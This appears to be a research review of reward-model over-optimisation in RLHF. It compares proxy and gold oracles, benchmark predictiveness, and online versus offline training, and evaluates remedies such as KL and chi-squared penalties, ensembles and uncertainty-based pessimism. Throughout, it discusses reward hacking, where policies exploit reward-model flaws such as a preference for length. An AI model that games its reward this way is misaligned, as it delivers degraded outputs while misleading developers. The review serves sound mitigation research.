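Training on the compressed oracle raised the gold score much more slowly than training on the less accurate proxies. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, one proxy did better than the gold oracle itself. With longer training, the gold score under the proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Low variance therefore mostly slows training, while inaccuracy limits how far it can safely go.

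After one pass, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures appear to cover only the six proxies, and the artificial one strongly affects them. Variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rank the five ordinary proxies identically, so we can't tell from those five which of the two matters. The evidence for variance as a separate factor comes from the compressed oracle and the gold oracle itself.

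In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. The lowest-scoring model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but because it was inaccurate, it did not produce the largest rise in gold reward.

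### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy also counts every mistake against a reward model, but some mistakes can speed up training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show this in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up to Razin and colleagues' work. In the simplified policy, how fast a response's logit grows depends on its probability as well as its score. Suppose an excellent response scores 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre one scores 0.8 and has a probability of 20%, and all the rest score −1. The mediocre response's logit initially grows about 18 times as fast as the excellent one's. The policy can then settle on the mediocre response for a long time. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre response at −1 would avoid this delay.

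Shang and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only fully correct responses could teach both. When the two were about equally hard, both schemes usually worked.

They also prove that errors on responses with a low enough initial probability barely affect training. But the required probability shrinks exponentially with training time, so the theorem gives little assurance about long runs, where training can still amplify rare flaws. With rewards between −1 and 1, a flaw may need to start with a probability below one in two million to change the policy by at most 1% after one unit of the theorem's time.

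Shang and colleagues used these results to adjust the accuracy measure. Their version ignores a mistake if every rejected response scores below the policy's average, since training generally doesn't reinforce such responses. They tested it on four policies, each trained with 13 reward models. It usually predicted the gain in gold score better than ordinary accuracy did, but all the correlations were below 0.4 and some were negative.

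### Benchmarks that try to predict training

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark designed to predict how good a policy will be after training. It includes 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena and 2,555 prompts, each with 32 sampled responses that a program can mark as right or wrong. To validate PPE, the researchers trained a model with different reward models and collected human votes on the resulting policies. Among top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the quality of the trained policies. This validation used DPO, as Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *R-Align*, so it is weaker evidence about online training.

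*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, and leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original. One of its six domains uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and also checks whether the score gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the gaps among right ones. The paper reports that benchmark scores correlate strongly with best-of-N results but are only a "helpful signal" for PPO. A high-scoring reward model could do much worse in PPO if it came from a different model lineage than the policy.

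Other benchmarks vary widely in how well they predict response quality. *ToolRM* (2025) tests reward models for language models that call external software. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compares a new multilingual benchmark, CARE, with the older M-RewardBench. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of individual users. The table gives correlations between benchmark scores and the quality of the resulting responses. The studies used different correlation measures, so only large differences between the values mean much.

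| Study | Reward models | Measure of the reward model | Correlation with best-of-N results | Correlation with trained policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen, Lou and colleagues | 10 | RewardBench accuracy | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| *ToolRM* | 11 | Its own benchmark | 0.84 | – |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* | 17 | M-RewardBench | – | Weaker than 0.32 |
| Same study | 17 | CARE | – | Above 0.77 |
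| *Personalized RewardBench* | Apparently 6 | Its own benchmark | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Lai and colleagues | Apparently 7 | RewardBench 2 accuracy | – | 0.38 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Accuracy on training prompts | – | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

General accuracy predicts selection better than it predicts training. The high figure for CARE suggests that a benchmark can predict training when it closely matches the task, although the figure comes from the researchers who built the benchmark. The smallest studies show little either way, because with six reward models a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

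Judges with nearly equal accuracy can train policies of very different quality. Lai and colleagues compared two judge models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. A Qwen3-8B policy improved when trained with Qwen3-14B as judge, but its average performance collapsed with RRM-32B, even though the reward rose in both runs. They attribute this to the judges' written reasons. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. For example, if a judge rightly preferred a comforting reply to someone upset about a failed presentation, but only because the reply used bullet points, a policy trained with that judge would learn to write bullet points.

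When a verdict counted as correct only if its reason also matched the reference explanation, the correlation between judge accuracy and policy quality rose from 0.22–0.38 to 0.92–0.96. This result is promising but preliminary, because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and checked the matches, and Lai and colleagues trained four of the judges themselves. The measure also ranked two judges in the wrong order in one direct comparison. Standard training lowered the 14B judge's score on this measure from 44.5 to 40.1 on the same benchmark, yet the policy trained with the lower-scoring judge did slightly better (59.4 compared with 59.1).

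### Ranking, spread and resistance to exploitation

A reward model can rank responses correctly, give clearly different scores to the policy's usual responses, and resist exploitation under heavy optimisation, but none of these properties guarantees the others. The bunched model ranks perfectly and can't be exploited, yet a capable policy learns very slowly from it. RM-Gemma-2B's scores are widely spread, but it ranks poorly. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), susceptibility to exploitation mattered more than RewardBench scores. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its scores by writing longer responses, while response lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

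High variance isn't always good, because it can come from errors. In the earlier example with ordinary, good and flawed responses, the oracle's reward variance under the base policy is 0.166, compared with 0.094 for the true reward. Half of the oracle's variance comes from the rare flawed responses, but its accuracy and variance alone would suggest that it is a good reward model for training a policy.

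The three properties also differ in how easily a developer can measure them. Estimating spread takes only sampled responses and their scores. Measuring ranking accuracy requires reliable labels, preferably on responses like those the policy will produce. Measuring resistance to exploitation requires optimising against the reward model and checking the results with a better source of judgments. PPE includes a less demanding version of this test, which tracks the quality of the selected response as the number of samples rises to 32. If quality peaks before 32 samples and then declines, the reward model is already failing.

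However, best-of-32 reaches a divergence of only about 2.5 nats. The test would catch the flaw in the example, because mean true reward is already past its peak at N = 32. But it would almost certainly miss a flaw that occurred once in 10,000 responses, because such a flaw would appear in only 0.3% of sets of 32.

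## Why do online methods beat offline ones when both use the same labels?

Developers can fit a policy directly to a fixed set of labelled pairs, as offline DPO does, or train it online against a reward model fitted to the same pairs. Online training usually produces better policies. This is surprising because a reward model can lose information about preferences that was in its dataset but can't add any, and sampling more responses from the policy adds none either. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) examines why online training still does better.

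*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compared online and offline DPO on Pythia models that summarised Reddit posts. Both runs used the same starting policy and preference data. For the online runs, the researchers sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with a reward model fitted to the same data, and trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. The 1.4-billion-parameter policy won 49.7% of comparisons after offline training and 56.1% after online training. The 2.8-billion-parameter policy won 54.9% after offline training and 60.8% after online training.

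Extra training steps don't explain the difference. A second offline pass raised the smaller policy only to 52.2%, while online training starting from the offline-trained policy reached 59.3% without any new human labels. Besides coming from a different source, the two summaries in an online pair usually differed more than those in an offline pair, because they were the best and worst of 25.

### When both routes lead to the same policy

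Under ideal conditions the two methods give identical results. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the functions β log(π/π_base), where π is any policy that the language model can represent. Fitting the reward model then amounts to choosing the policy π̂ that best explains the labels, and the fitted reward is

r̂ = β log(π̂/π_base).

KL-regularised training multiplies π_base by exp(r̂/β), which equals π̂/π_base, so it returns π̂. DPO would have found the same policy directly.

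*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves versions of this result with and without a base policy. The version with a base policy also assumes that the language model can represent the policies that fit the labels best. Both versions assume exact optimisation, and neither depends on how well the data cover the possible responses. Any advantage of online training must therefore come from imperfect optimisation or from a difference in what the two models can represent or learn.

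### A controlled comparison on four tasks

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the methods on summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena. An 11-billion-parameter T5 model acted as the gold oracle and relabelled the pairs in each dataset. In the offline runs, a 770-million-parameter policy learned directly from these labels. In the online runs, a proxy of the same size learned from the same labels, then labelled new pairs from the policy.

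The online and offline runs both used identity preference optimisation (IPO). IPO measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and penalises the squared difference between this increase and a fixed target. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, KL weights and training lengths for the offline runs but only one configuration for the online runs, which favoured offline training.

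As KL divergence grew, the gold oracle's rating of both kinds of policy rose and then fell, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. At the same divergence, the online policies were generally better. They also peaked higher on all four tasks, and the gaps were larger on summarisation and helpfulness. The paper plots these gaps as curves and doesn't tabulate them.

Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations.

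| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more responses | Train offline on all the pairs from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs from the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the base policy |
| The proxy classifies pairs more accurately than an offline policy does | Compare classification accuracy with response quality | The proxy is more accurate, but policies that classify better don't write better responses |
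| The loss suits online data better | Train only on the winning responses | Gap remains on two of three tasks |
| The policies are too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | Gap narrows slowly |

The coverage test is the most informative. Training on the data from an online run in its original order reproduces that run, because the policy starts from the same parameters and receives the same data. A little shuffling did no harm, but more shuffling made the results much worse. So it matters whether the policy sees each pair when it is likely to produce such responses itself. Coverage may still be part of the explanation, because shuffled online data worked about as well as online training with the loss that used only winning responses. With larger policies, shuffled data also came closer to online training on two of three tasks.

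Offline training benefited more from responses close to the starting policy than from high-quality responses. It worked better on pairs with one response from the base policy and one from step 800 of an online run than on pairs with one response from step 800 and one from step 4,000. The original dataset was also hard to improve on. Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned the base policy on all the responses in that dataset, so the responses resembled what the policy already produced.

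An offline policy can lower its loss without writing better responses. Offline policies ranked 60–70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, but online policies wrote better responses despite ranking fewer than half correctly. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses each start with a probability of 1%, and training lowers them to 0.1% and 0.001%. The policy now ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, but it gives the chosen response less often. The lost 1.9 percentage points have gone to other responses, which may be worse than both. In all of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the chosen responses became less likely, and their probability fell most steeply in offline training.

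The online runs may have had an advantage because the proxy took both responses as input together, whereas a policy used as a classifier scores each one separately. The two models therefore couldn't represent the same functions, and the equivalence result didn't apply.

### When the labels also differ

Guo and colleagues found a larger advantage for online methods, but their offline policies learned from existing human labels, while PaLM 2-L labelled the online pairs. On summarisation, human raters preferred the online DPO policy in 63.7% of comparisons and the offline one in 7.7%, and rated the rest as ties. The figures were 58.6% and 20.2% on helpfulness, and 60.3% and 3.8% on harmlessness.

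They also varied the size of the labelling model on the summarisation task, keeping the policy at the smallest size, XS. The table gives the online policy's win rates as judged by Gemini Pro.

| Labelling model | Against the base policy | Against offline DPO | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.3% | 35.8% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% | 87.5% |

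Online training with either of the smaller labelling models improved on the base policy but lost to offline training on human labels, so fresh responses didn't make up for weaker labels. A weak labelling model can still help a stronger policy. On the helpfulness task, a PaLM 2-S policy trained online with labels from PaLM 2-XS beat offline DPO in 59.4% of comparisons, compared with 89.3% when PaLM 2-L supplied the labels.

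Guo and colleagues also ran online DPO with the reward model from their experiments on reinforcement learning from AI feedback in place of PaLM 2-L. The resulting policy won fewer than 30% of comparisons with the policy trained on PaLM 2-L's direct labels. This fits their point that a fixed reward model's old data doesn't match the policy as it changes. But querying PaLM 2-L also provides new labels, so the result doesn't explain why online training helps when online and offline methods use the same labels.

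### Offline methods over-optimise too

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that offline policies can over-optimise even though they never query an oracle about their own responses. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a method that stops increasing the chosen response's lead once it reaches a fixed margin. They tried seven KL weights for each method and had GPT-4 judge the summaries.

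With all three methods, quality first rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the base policy. Under weak regularisation, most policies peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these results, but so did the quadratic form in √KL that they used for best-of-N.

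Part of the reason is that the offline loss depends only on the responses in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with three possible responses, of which the dataset compares only two. Each of these two labelled responses has won one comparison. The base policy gives each labelled response 49% of the time and the unlabelled one 2% of the time. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two labelled responses, so the base policy has the same, lowest possible loss as a policy that gives each labelled response 1% of the time and the unlabelled one 98% of the time.

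A reward model fitted to these labels would have no information about the unlabelled response either. But online training samples from the policy, so when the unlabelled response appears, the KL penalty counts against it. At β = 1, the reward model would have to overrate that response by 7.8 points relative to the others before KL-regularised training settled on giving it 98% probability. DPO can reach the same policy without any such error.

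### Sampling shows where the policy has moved

*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) turns this difference into a theorem about coverage. The loss in true performance under RLHF is at most a constant times

C · √(reward model's error).

Here C is a coverage coefficient for policies within a certain KL divergence of the base policy. The corresponding bound for DPO requires coverage of every possible policy, because DPO's loss doesn't keep the trained policy near the base one. The bound for RLHF is therefore never worse and can be much better. It can still be weak, because a policy with a small KL divergence from the base policy can have a very large coverage coefficient.

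The paper also proposes hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which applies the DPO loss to the labelled pairs and a KL penalty to unlabelled responses from the current policy. These online samples contain no information about preferences, but they show where the policy now places probability, which the KL penalty needs. The limit on what a reward model can learn from a dataset doesn't apply to this information.

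*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) shows that even the regularisation built into offline losses weakens as the policy π moves away from the base policy. Let ρ be log(π/π_base) for the chosen response minus the same quantity for the rejected one. Near the start of training, the loss is approximately the sum of a constant, a term in ρ that favours increasing ρ, and a term in ρ² that limits the increase. When the response pairs are sampled from the current policy, the gradient of the ρ² term is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence between the current and base policies. When the pairs are sampled from the base policy, this holds only while the two policies are close.

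In the earlier example with ordinary, good and flawed responses, most of the trained policy's responses are flawed at β = 0.5. For a simplified policy with one adjustable number per response type, the ρ² term then pushes their probability down 18 times as strongly with the policy's own pairs as with base pairs. The effect is much weaker with base pairs because the offline data contain very few flawed responses.

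This account is compatible with Tang and colleagues' shuffling test. Their shuffled data covered the responses that the online policy had produced, but an offline policy trained on that data could still learn to produce responses outside it. However, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports evidence that better regularisation is not the whole explanation.

### Judging may be easier to learn than generating

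*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* instead favours the explanation that a reward model has an easier task to learn than a policy does. For many problems, checking an answer is much simpler than producing one. Checking a proposed factorisation, for example, only requires multiplying the factors, while finding the factors of a large number can be very hard. A reward model might learn the rule for checking from a modest number of labelled pairs, whereas an offline policy would have to learn to factor from the same pairs.

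Online training can then use the learned rule to score as many new attempts as the developer can generate. The policy still has to learn the harder task, but it trains on far more attempts. In effect, training searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, rather than all the policies the language model can represent. This smaller search needs less data, which could explain an advantage even though the reward model contains no new information.

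Reward models are often at least as large as the policy, so "simple" refers to the rule the model learns, not the size of the network. The paper finds less evidence against this explanation than against the others it tests, including a computational benefit from sampling and the reward model's ability to learn from more varied data. According to the paper, though, the other factors are hard to rule out.

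Searching only among policies that suit simple rewards is also a disadvantage if the true reward is not simple. If a reward model learned a rule such as "longer is better", online training would find the policies that suit that rule.

### Which model is too simple?

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that RLHF, DPO or online DPO can each perform best, depending on what the reward model and the policy can represent. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the ideal response distribution, RLHF can still use accurate scores to choose among the available policies. DPO has to express the reward through the policy, so the policy's limits also distort the reward. If the policy is flexible but the reward model is too simple, DPO avoids the reward model's limits because it doesn't use a separate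 one.

Online DPO can beat both when the reward model and the policy have equivalent limitations and neither can represent the ideal solution. New labels are one way this can happen. Suppose the ideal answer has 200 words and the penalty grows with the square of the error, so an answer loses 1 point if it is off by 100 words and 4 points if it is off by 200. The base policy's answer lengths are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 100 words and a standard deviation of 50. The labels reveal differences in score, but the model can only represent a reward that is linear in length.

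The best straight-line fit to the base policy's answers gains 2 points per 100 words. Training on it at β = 0.1 raises the average length to 600 words, far past the ideal. If an accurate oracle keeps labelling new answers as the policy changes, the fitted slope flattens near 200 words, and training in small steps settles at about 183. Online training that samples new responses but keeps the original line would still end at 600, so the advantage in this example comes from the new labels.

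Shi and colleagues also construct a case where RLHF needs far fewer labels than DPO, even though limits on what the models can represent don't cause the gap. The true reward is sparse, which in a simple model means that only a few of many possible features affect it. A reward model can exploit that sparsity, but the sparsity may be much harder to recover once DPO has expressed the reward through the policy's probabilities. This supports the idea that judging can be easier to learn than generating, though a constructed case can't show how common such rewards are.

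### When offline training does as well

Actual training never meets the conditions for exact equivalence, but the experiments suggest when the gap should be small. Offline training benefits from pairs close to what the policy currently produces. On Chatbot Arena, training only on the winning responses matched the online results and slightly exceeded them at large KL divergences. Tang and colleagues also cite a study by Tajwar and colleagues in which online training had no clear advantage when the offline data already contained the highest-reward responses.

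Developers can also update the dataset during training. An offline method that is repeatedly given new pairs from the latest policy is effectively online, even if each update uses stored data. The slightly shuffled runs did as well as the unshuffled one, so the responses don't have to come from exactly the current policy.

If online methods win because judging is easier to learn than generating, their advantage should shrink on tasks where the two are about equally hard. Better labels can also outweigh the benefit of online sampling. Guo and colleagues found that offline training on human labels beat online training on labels from PaLM 2-XS.

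### How quickly online training learns from a correct oracle

Online training can learn very efficiently when its assumptions hold. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) analyses a procedure with no deliberate exploration. In each round, the current policy generates responses to a new prompt and an oracle labels which is best. The procedure then refits the reward model to all the labels so far and derives the next policy from the original base policy using the KL-regularised formula.

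Kang defines regret as the total, over all rounds, of the difference in true reward between the best response and the one the fitted reward model ranks highest. Kang proves that expected regret stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds there are. Di Wu and colleagues had earlier proved a bound that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but their regret measures how well the whole policy matches the ideal KL-regularised one. The reward model can identify the best response while the policy is still adjusting the probabilities of the others.

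The proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward, and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model or its extension to more than two responses. It also assumes that, under every reward the model can represent, the best response to each prompt scores higher than every alternative by at least some fixed margin. This rules out near-ties, which are common among long answers that differ by only a few words.

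In a simulation with six possible responses and 25 unknown weights, the total regret levelled off after about 100 rounds. The theoretical limit on total regret can be far larger. For pairwise labels and rewards between −B and B, this limit contains a factor of e^(8B/β), because the policy may rarely produce the responses that would correct the reward model. With B = 1, the factor is about 3,000 at β = 1 and more than 10^34 at β = 0.1.

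Kang's analysis shows that offline data from the base policy also allow fast learning, so it doesn't explain why online training beats offline training. The expected regret of the top-ranked response falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, and the offline bound doesn't contain the large factor above. Both guarantees assume exact fitting, so they leave out the difficulties that seem to separate the methods in practice.

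Neither guarantee protects against a systematically wrong oracle, because both measure regret by the reward that generates the labels. The flawed oracle in the earlier example can meet Kang's conditions, since a reward model can represent its scores and the flawed response leads by two points. Online training then quickly learns to rank the flawed response first. Regret stops growing under the oracle's scores, but choosing the top-ranked response loses two points of true reward every round compared with a good response.

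## Which remedies work against an imperfect oracle, and what do they cost?

Fresh labels from a better source can correct an oracle's errors, and a critic can help a judge model detect some of them. Developers who have neither can still limit the harm by holding the policy near its starting point, lowering the scores of doubtful responses, or training for the worst oracle consistent with the labels. These three methods mostly leave systematic errors in place.

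### KL penalties and early stopping

Limiting KL divergence from the base policy bounds how far the mean true reward can fall, whatever errors the oracle makes. If true rewards span a range R and training ends K nats from the base policy, the fall is at most R√(K/2). This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much probability can shift between responses at a given divergence. In the example with ordinary, good and flawed responses, R is 2, so a divergence of 0.02 nats limits the fall to 0.2 points. At 2 nats the limit is 2 points, the whole range, so the bound provides no protection.

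The inequality restricts improvement just as tightly. The KL penalty also doesn't correct the oracle's errors, because the trained policy still multiplies each response's probability by exp(error/β). In the example, the best KL weight (β ≈ 2.2) raises the mean true reward only from 0.08 to 0.095, whereas perfect labels would raise it to 0.42 at β = 0.5.

Stopping training early limits how far the policy moves from the base policy, much as a divergence penalty does. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty gave no better gold score at the same divergence. Early stopping also takes slightly less compute, since a penalty requires the base policy's probability for every sampled response.

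### When rare errors are very large

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely if the oracle's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a very large overrating falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. The average of exp(error/β) under the base policy is then infinite for every KL coefficient β, so the KL-regularised objective has no maximum.

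Suppose the probability that the oracle overrates a base response by more than t points is 1/t², for t above 1. The base policy then produces a response overrated by more than a million points once in 10^12 responses. A policy that gives such responses 0.01% of the time, and otherwise matches the base policy, has a divergence of only 0.0017 nats, but the overrating adds at least 100 points to its mean proxy reward. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the same divergence could raise the mean error by at most 0.06 points.

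The true reward of this policy hardly changes, because 99.99% of its responses are the same as before. The training is therefore merely wasted, unless some of the rare responses are extremely harmful. A developer who monitored only proxy reward and divergence would see a very large gain in proxy reward with almost no increase in divergence.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, lowering the KL weight can raise the true reward without limit. They also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. This is reassuring about the size of rare errors, but it doesn't show whether the errors are independent of quality. The oracle in the example has only three possible scores, so its errors can't be heavy-tailed, but training on it still fails because the error depends on quality and falls on bad responses.

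### A penalty on the coverage coefficient

KL divergence barely registers a rare response that training multiplies many times over. The chi-squared divergence registers it much more strongly, because it equals C − 1, where C is the coverage coefficient E_base[w²]. Training with this penalty maximises

E_π[r̂] − (β/2)(C − 1).

As long as no response's probability reaches zero, the solution multiplies each response's probability by

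w(y) = 1 + (r̂(y) − E_base[r̂])/β.

The multiplier now grows linearly with the score, rather than exponentially as under a KL penalty. The change in true reward is exactly Cov_base(r*, r̂)/β, whereas under a KL penalty this formula is only an approximation for large β. An oracle whose scores correlate positively with quality therefore improves the policy until β is so small that some responses get zero probability.

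The table applies both penalties to the example, where the covariance is 0.050.

| β | Mean true reward, KL penalty | Mean true reward, chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | −0.60 | 0.18 |
| 0.12 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | −1.00 | 0.08 |
| 0.02 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The two penalties measure different things, so the rows don't compare equal amounts of restraint, but the chi-squared penalty does better when each uses its best β, reaching 0.50 against 0.095 for the KL penalty. Below β = 0.12, ordinary responses have vanished and further optimisation replaces good responses with flawed ones, so the penalty delays the failure but doesn't remove its cause.

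The guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the errors. The trained policy's average overrating is at most √(C · ε²), where ε² is the oracle's mean squared error on base responses, and

√(C · ε²) ≤ (β/2)C + ε²/(2β).

The first term on the right grows with C exactly as fast as the penalty does. Whatever the policy could gain by moving toward overrated responses, the penalty takes away. Compared with a good policy whose coverage coefficient is C_good, the loss in true reward is then at most

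(β/2)C_good + ε²/(2β) + ε√C_good.

Setting β = ε/√C_good makes this bound 2ε√C_good, which is eight times the lower bound that Huang and colleagues proved for selecting responses without training. In the example, the formula gives β = 0.12, which is the best row in the table. The actual loss there is 0.5 points, but the bound only guarantees a loss of at most 2.7, which is more than the whole range of true rewards. The formula also requires ε and C_good, and developers usually know neither.

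Huang, Zhan and colleagues developed this approach for offline training in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024). They combine the two penalties by replacing log w with w + log w in DPO's reward formula, which takes one line of code.

A chi-squared penalty gives a weak guarantee when the best responses are rare. A policy that always gives a one-in-a-million response has a C of one million, so the guarantee for matching it is 2,000ε. Huang, Block and colleagues built a version of best-of-N that uses the same penalty. According to Yu and colleagues, its quality doesn't fall as N grows, but it rarely beats ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N. They attribute this to the penalty treating all unfamiliar responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to score them wrongly.

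### Combining several reward models

An ensemble replaces one reward model with several, trained from different random starting points or on different samples of the labels. Developers can average the scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty that grows with the spread of the scores. Taking the lowest is more cautious than averaging because a response needs a high score from every model.

Coste and colleagues tested these combinations in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using the design of Gao and colleagues and adding a version with 25% label noise. The cautious combinations almost eliminated over-optimisation under best-of-N and improved its results by up to 70%. Under PPO they reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering quality.

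*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles of reward models worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds beat a single reward model, but neither eliminated exploitation, because for some flaws all the members made similar errors.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues' theorem on averaging reward models explains both results, because its 1/√n guarantee requires the models' errors to be independent and to average zero. The guarantee also weakens as β falls. For rewards between −1 and 1, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 can multiply the bound on the loss by about 15, and keeping the same bound would then take more than 200 times as many reward models.

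If the members share an error of size b and each also has an independent error of size s, the mean squared error of the average is

b² + s²/n.

Adding members to the ensemble reduces only the second term. The table shows the effect on an ensemble of five in the example, at β = 0.5. Some members overrate flawed responses by four points, and the rest score everything correctly.

| Members that overrate flawed responses | Mean true reward, average score | Mean true reward, lowest score |
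|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 4 | −0.06 | 0.42 |
| 5 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

Taking the lowest score in an ensemble works as long as one member is right, but one member that underrates good responses can do just as much to distort the result. If one of five otherwise accurate reward models scored good responses no higher than ordinary ones, taking the lowest score would reduce the mean true reward from 0.42 to 0.09, while averaging would reduce it only to 0.33.

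Ensembles also multiply the compute and storage needed for reward models, and every model must score every response. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, propose a single reward model that represents its own uncertainty by describing each response with a few non-negative factors and attaching a probability distribution to the strength of each. They report less over-optimisation and better results on unfamiliar data. Keeping only a few factors may remove features that correlated with the labels by chance. But if raters really prefer longer answers, length helps predict their choices, and a model that fits those choices well will probably keep it.

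### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar responses

Yu and colleagues estimate uncertainty from one existing reward model, without any new labels. They take the reward model's internal representation of a response at some layer and train a small second network to reproduce it. The training data are the base policy's own responses to a set of prompts. The second network should reproduce typical responses well and unusual ones badly, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. Best-of-N then selects the response with the highest

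r̂(x, y) − k · (prediction error),

where k sets the strength of the pessimism. Yu and colleagues call the method *caution*, because researchers in reinforcement learning use the same kind of error to reward curiosity. Computing it costs about as much as scoring the response again.

They trained the second network only on GSM8K prompts and tested it on the three benchmarks where they had measured the decline of ordinary best-of-N. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

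| Selection by | GSM8K, best → 512 | MATH-500, best → 512 | BigBench-Hard, best → 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

Caution reduced the decline in every case. But ranking answers by familiarity alone, without the reward model's score, beat the reward model on all three benchmarks, and adding the score made the results worse on two. Much of the improvement therefore came from relying less on a poor reward model. Some may also have come from formatting. In one case study, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the answer was scored as unfamiliar probably because it lacked the required format.

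The method works less well when the second network learns to reproduce the output of a random network instead of the reward model's representation. Accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 then never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution. Larger second networks reproduced the representation more accurately but selected slightly worse responses. Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger networks also reproduced the representations of unusual responses well, so their errors no longer showed which responses were unfamiliar.

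Yu and colleagues prove an advantage in a simplified setting where responses are normally distributed vectors of features. The reward model is correct about familiar directions in this space and can be arbitrarily wrong about the others. Let q be the standard deviation of the score's spurious part divided by that of the true reward. Ordinary best-of-N then loses a fraction

1 − 1/√(1 + q²)

of the true reward that the best of the N responses would give. For q = 1 this is 29% at every N. With enough pessimism, the loss stays below a fixed number of points however large N becomes, so it shrinks as a share of the best response's reward, which keeps growing.

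The proof assumes that unfamiliar directions have no effect on true quality, so pessimism can't lose any quality by rejecting a new kind of good answer. Yu and colleagues' experiments don't measure that loss either. Adding a fourth kind of response to the example shows how large it could be. This response is excellent, with a true reward of 3, and occurs once in 1,000. With a perfect oracle, best-of-1,000 would find one 63% of the time and average about 2.3 points. A pessimistic rule strong enough to reject flawed responses, which are ten times as common and also have a proxy reward of 3, would reject the excellent ones too. It would almost always return a good response and average 1 point.

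The experiments also test only selection. Training a policy on the adjusted score would make that score the new proxy, and could favour responses that the reward model overrates and the second network wrongly scores as familiar.

### Training for the worst plausible oracle

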